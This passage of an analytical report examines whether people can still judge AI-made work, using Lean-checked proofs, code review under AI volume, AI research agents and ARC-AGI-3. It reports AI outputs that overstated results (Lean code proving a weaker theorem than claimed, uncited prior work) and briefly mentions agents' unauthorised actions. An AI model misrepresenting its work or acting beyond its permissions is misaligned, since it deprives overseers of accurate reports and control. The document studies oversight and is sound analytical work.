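The computer-checkable proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The computer checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. SiliconANGLE points out that readers therefore don't have to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

Lean is probably the best example of a tool that extends human judgement, because it lets people learn that a theorem is true even if they could never follow the proof. But people still have to answer several questions themselves.

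| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal proof establish the formal statement? | Lean |
| Does the formal statement match the original problem? | Someone who understands both |
| Is the argument in the written paper sound? | Someone who can follow the paper |
| Is the result new? | Someone who knows the earlier work |
| Does it matter? | Specialists in the field |

The written argument can be wrong even when Lean accepts a proof of the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to turn a faulty argument into Lean. The theorem was that

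$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

Their argument used the wrong factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives $-1$ at $x=0$, whereas $p(0)$ is 1. The chatbot wrote a proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true, but a user who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a result from OpenAI. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. One lemma in the written paper relies on bounds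 on four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest theorem in the Lean code relies on five, so the Lean theorem proves less. Another estimate differs between the paper and the code in both its statement and its proof.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So mathematicians may have good reason to believe the theorem but still have to check the paper line by line. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating faithfully into Lean is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can always do. People can still check a particular translation.

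A dispute about another OpenAI result shows why the formal statement matters. In October, the company announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists at first withheld the 1,147-page proof and later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem statement explicitly rules out unless the solver also proves further properties. A critic could make this objection by comparing the formal statement in the code with the official one, without following the proof. Within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to produce their own explanations of the code.

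Knowledge of the literature can be just as important. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but the model had found existing papers that the mathematician who kept the list didn't know about. Scientific American reported that two of OpenAI's most exciting results from August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

When OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how quickly computers can solve certain problems, it recruited experts to examine the result. According to Inc. Russia, they included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Few AI-made results will get reviewers this well qualified.

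Formal proof may be much less useful for other flagged inputs. A developer can state precisely, and perhaps prove, that a program never deletes a certain file, but nobody knows how to state precisely that a plan is good for people. For the flagged inputs that worry Byrnes and Armstrong, nobody has settled, in many cases, what the right statement to prove would be.

### Code written faster than people can review it

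The usual problem with reviewing AI-written code seems to be a lack of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. About 90% of the pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

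The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table converts these percentages into numbers for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

| Review by people | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
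| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number with no human review had grown ninefold. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The study does not show that reviewers found the code harder to understand. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, but they did not need more rounds of revision, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss some defects and incidents, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains.

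Under the report's definition, however, an input can become unjudgeable because the judge has less time. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer with the same total hours would have to read a typical one about three and a half times as fast. A detector could help by flagging the changes that need careful reading, but reviewers would still need enough time to read them.

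### Two AI-written papers that experts rejected

Experts can still judge some ambitious AI-made work with confidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the Claude model that ran it, and access to additional computing power. One agent studied the personas that language models adopt. The other tried to design a way to detect when tables of data no longer resembled the training data.

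Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, with confidence of 4 and 5 out of 5. The second agent had tested a few signals inside a model without success and then concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other reviewer, David Africa, found the experimental choices bizarre and thought they had been made after the fact.

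The agents had done all the engineering without human help, so they failed in judgement, and the experts could see it. This favours the optimistic view, but these experts had spent months on the same questions, and a company will rarely have such reviewers for each flag. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that when two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, assessed the same papers, they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

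The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers may have been harsher because they knew AI had written them. It may also be easier to recognise bad research than to confirm good research. The agents' first drafts were so hard to follow that Kirgis and colleagues asked for clearer ones, and both reviewers still complained about the writing. A reviewer can reject a research paper for that, but a proof can be correct even if nobody understands it.

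AI reviewers might help extend human judgement here. They found many of the same faults as the experts and, in the final self-reviews, never recommended accepting the agents' papers. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether these reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

### Games that people can solve

ARC-AGI-3 partially measures what people can do that AI models can't. It is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve every game. The best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 62.7% by September on the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

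In March, these games were a clear example of unfamiliar tasks on which human help would have been valuable. Six months later, much of the human advantage had disappeared. The two-region argument predicts this kind of change, in which AI systems catch up on things people can do.

The scores measure success, though, not familiarity. A detector might flag a game that a model can solve, because the game is unlike anything in the model's training data. It might miss a game that the model fails, because the game looks familiar, and then no one who could help would be alerted. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can detect its own failures. Because the designers chose games that people can solve, the results don't show how often AI systems will encounter inputs people can't judge.

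The gap between people and models can also depend on the surrounding software. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. Armstrong could reply that he expects gains like this on tests. The rapid progress weakens the claim that people will keep a large advantage on games like these, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations that nobody has made into a test.

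### Counting flags and weighing consequences

The two sides may be making different forecasts. One counts flagged inputs, and the other asks which ones could do the most harm.

Suppose a company's detector raises 100,000 flags a month on world-supplied novelty and 1,000 on AI-made work. Reviewers can judge 99% of the flags on world-supplied novelty but only half of those on AI-made work. The table shows what happens if the flags on AI-made work increase and everything else stays the same.

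| Monthly flags on AI-made work | Unjudgeable flags from both sources | Unjudgeable share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | 51,000 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 46% |

Reviewers can judge half of the flagged AI-made work and nearly all of the other flagged inputs, so the flags they can't judge never become a majority, however much AI-made work there is. If they could judge only 20% of the flagged AI-made work, the flags they can't judge would become a majority once that work produced about 163,000 flags a month. Growth in AI-made work therefore isn't enough to establish the pessimistic forecast unless reviewers also can't judge most of the flags on that work.

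The forecast can look very different when weighted by harm instead of by number of flags. If reviewers err on half of the flags they can't judge and 2% of the others, the first row gives 2,480 errors on world-supplied novelty and 260 on AI-made work. If an error on AI-made work does 100 times as much harm, that work accounts for 1% of the flags but about 91% of the expected harm. The two sources do equal harm if an error on AI-made work is about 9.5 times as harmful. If all errors are equally harmful, AI-made work accounts for only about 9% of the harm.

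The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that the inputs hardest to judge are also the most dangerous. Some of the mathematics manuscripts may be beyond almost everyone, but a wrong proof mostly wastes mathematicians' time. A mistake in working software can do more damage, though programmers can probably judge most changes if they have time to read them. The agents' unauthorised actions could do serious harm, but they were easy to recognise as wrong. An unfamiliar plan, such as one for a new biological process, would be more worrying if people couldn't judge it and carrying it out could do great harm.

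### What would have to be true

The optimistic forecast by number is right only if ordinary changes in the world keep causing a large share of the flags, or if people can judge most AI-made work. If AI systems learn to handle new languages and products as they arrive, fewer easy flags will reach reviewers. Reviewers would then depend more on tools like Lean, honest explanations of what a plan would do, or a way to divide large pieces of work into parts they can check. They would also need enough time, which the software company's reviewers increasingly lacked.

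The pessimistic forecast is that most flagged inputs will be ones humans cannot judge. This requires AI-made work to supply most of the flags, and most of that work to be beyond the available reviewers, even with help. Detectors must also keep flagging the work as unfamiliar, which they may not do. If a developer trains the next model on hundreds of AI-written proofs, similar proofs may stop raising flags before anyone has understood the first batch. Inputs that humans cannot judge would then be common overall but make up few of the flags.

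The pessimistic forecast requires far fewer unjudgeable flags when measured by consequences than by count. A few hundred a month could matter more than 100,000 easy ones if reviewers approve harmful plans among them. The optimists are right about consequences too only if people can judge the most dangerous inputs, or recognise that they can't and refuse to proceed. A company might be able to refuse 500 plans a month that nobody can judge, but refusing 500,000 would mean giving up much of the work it built its AI systems to do.
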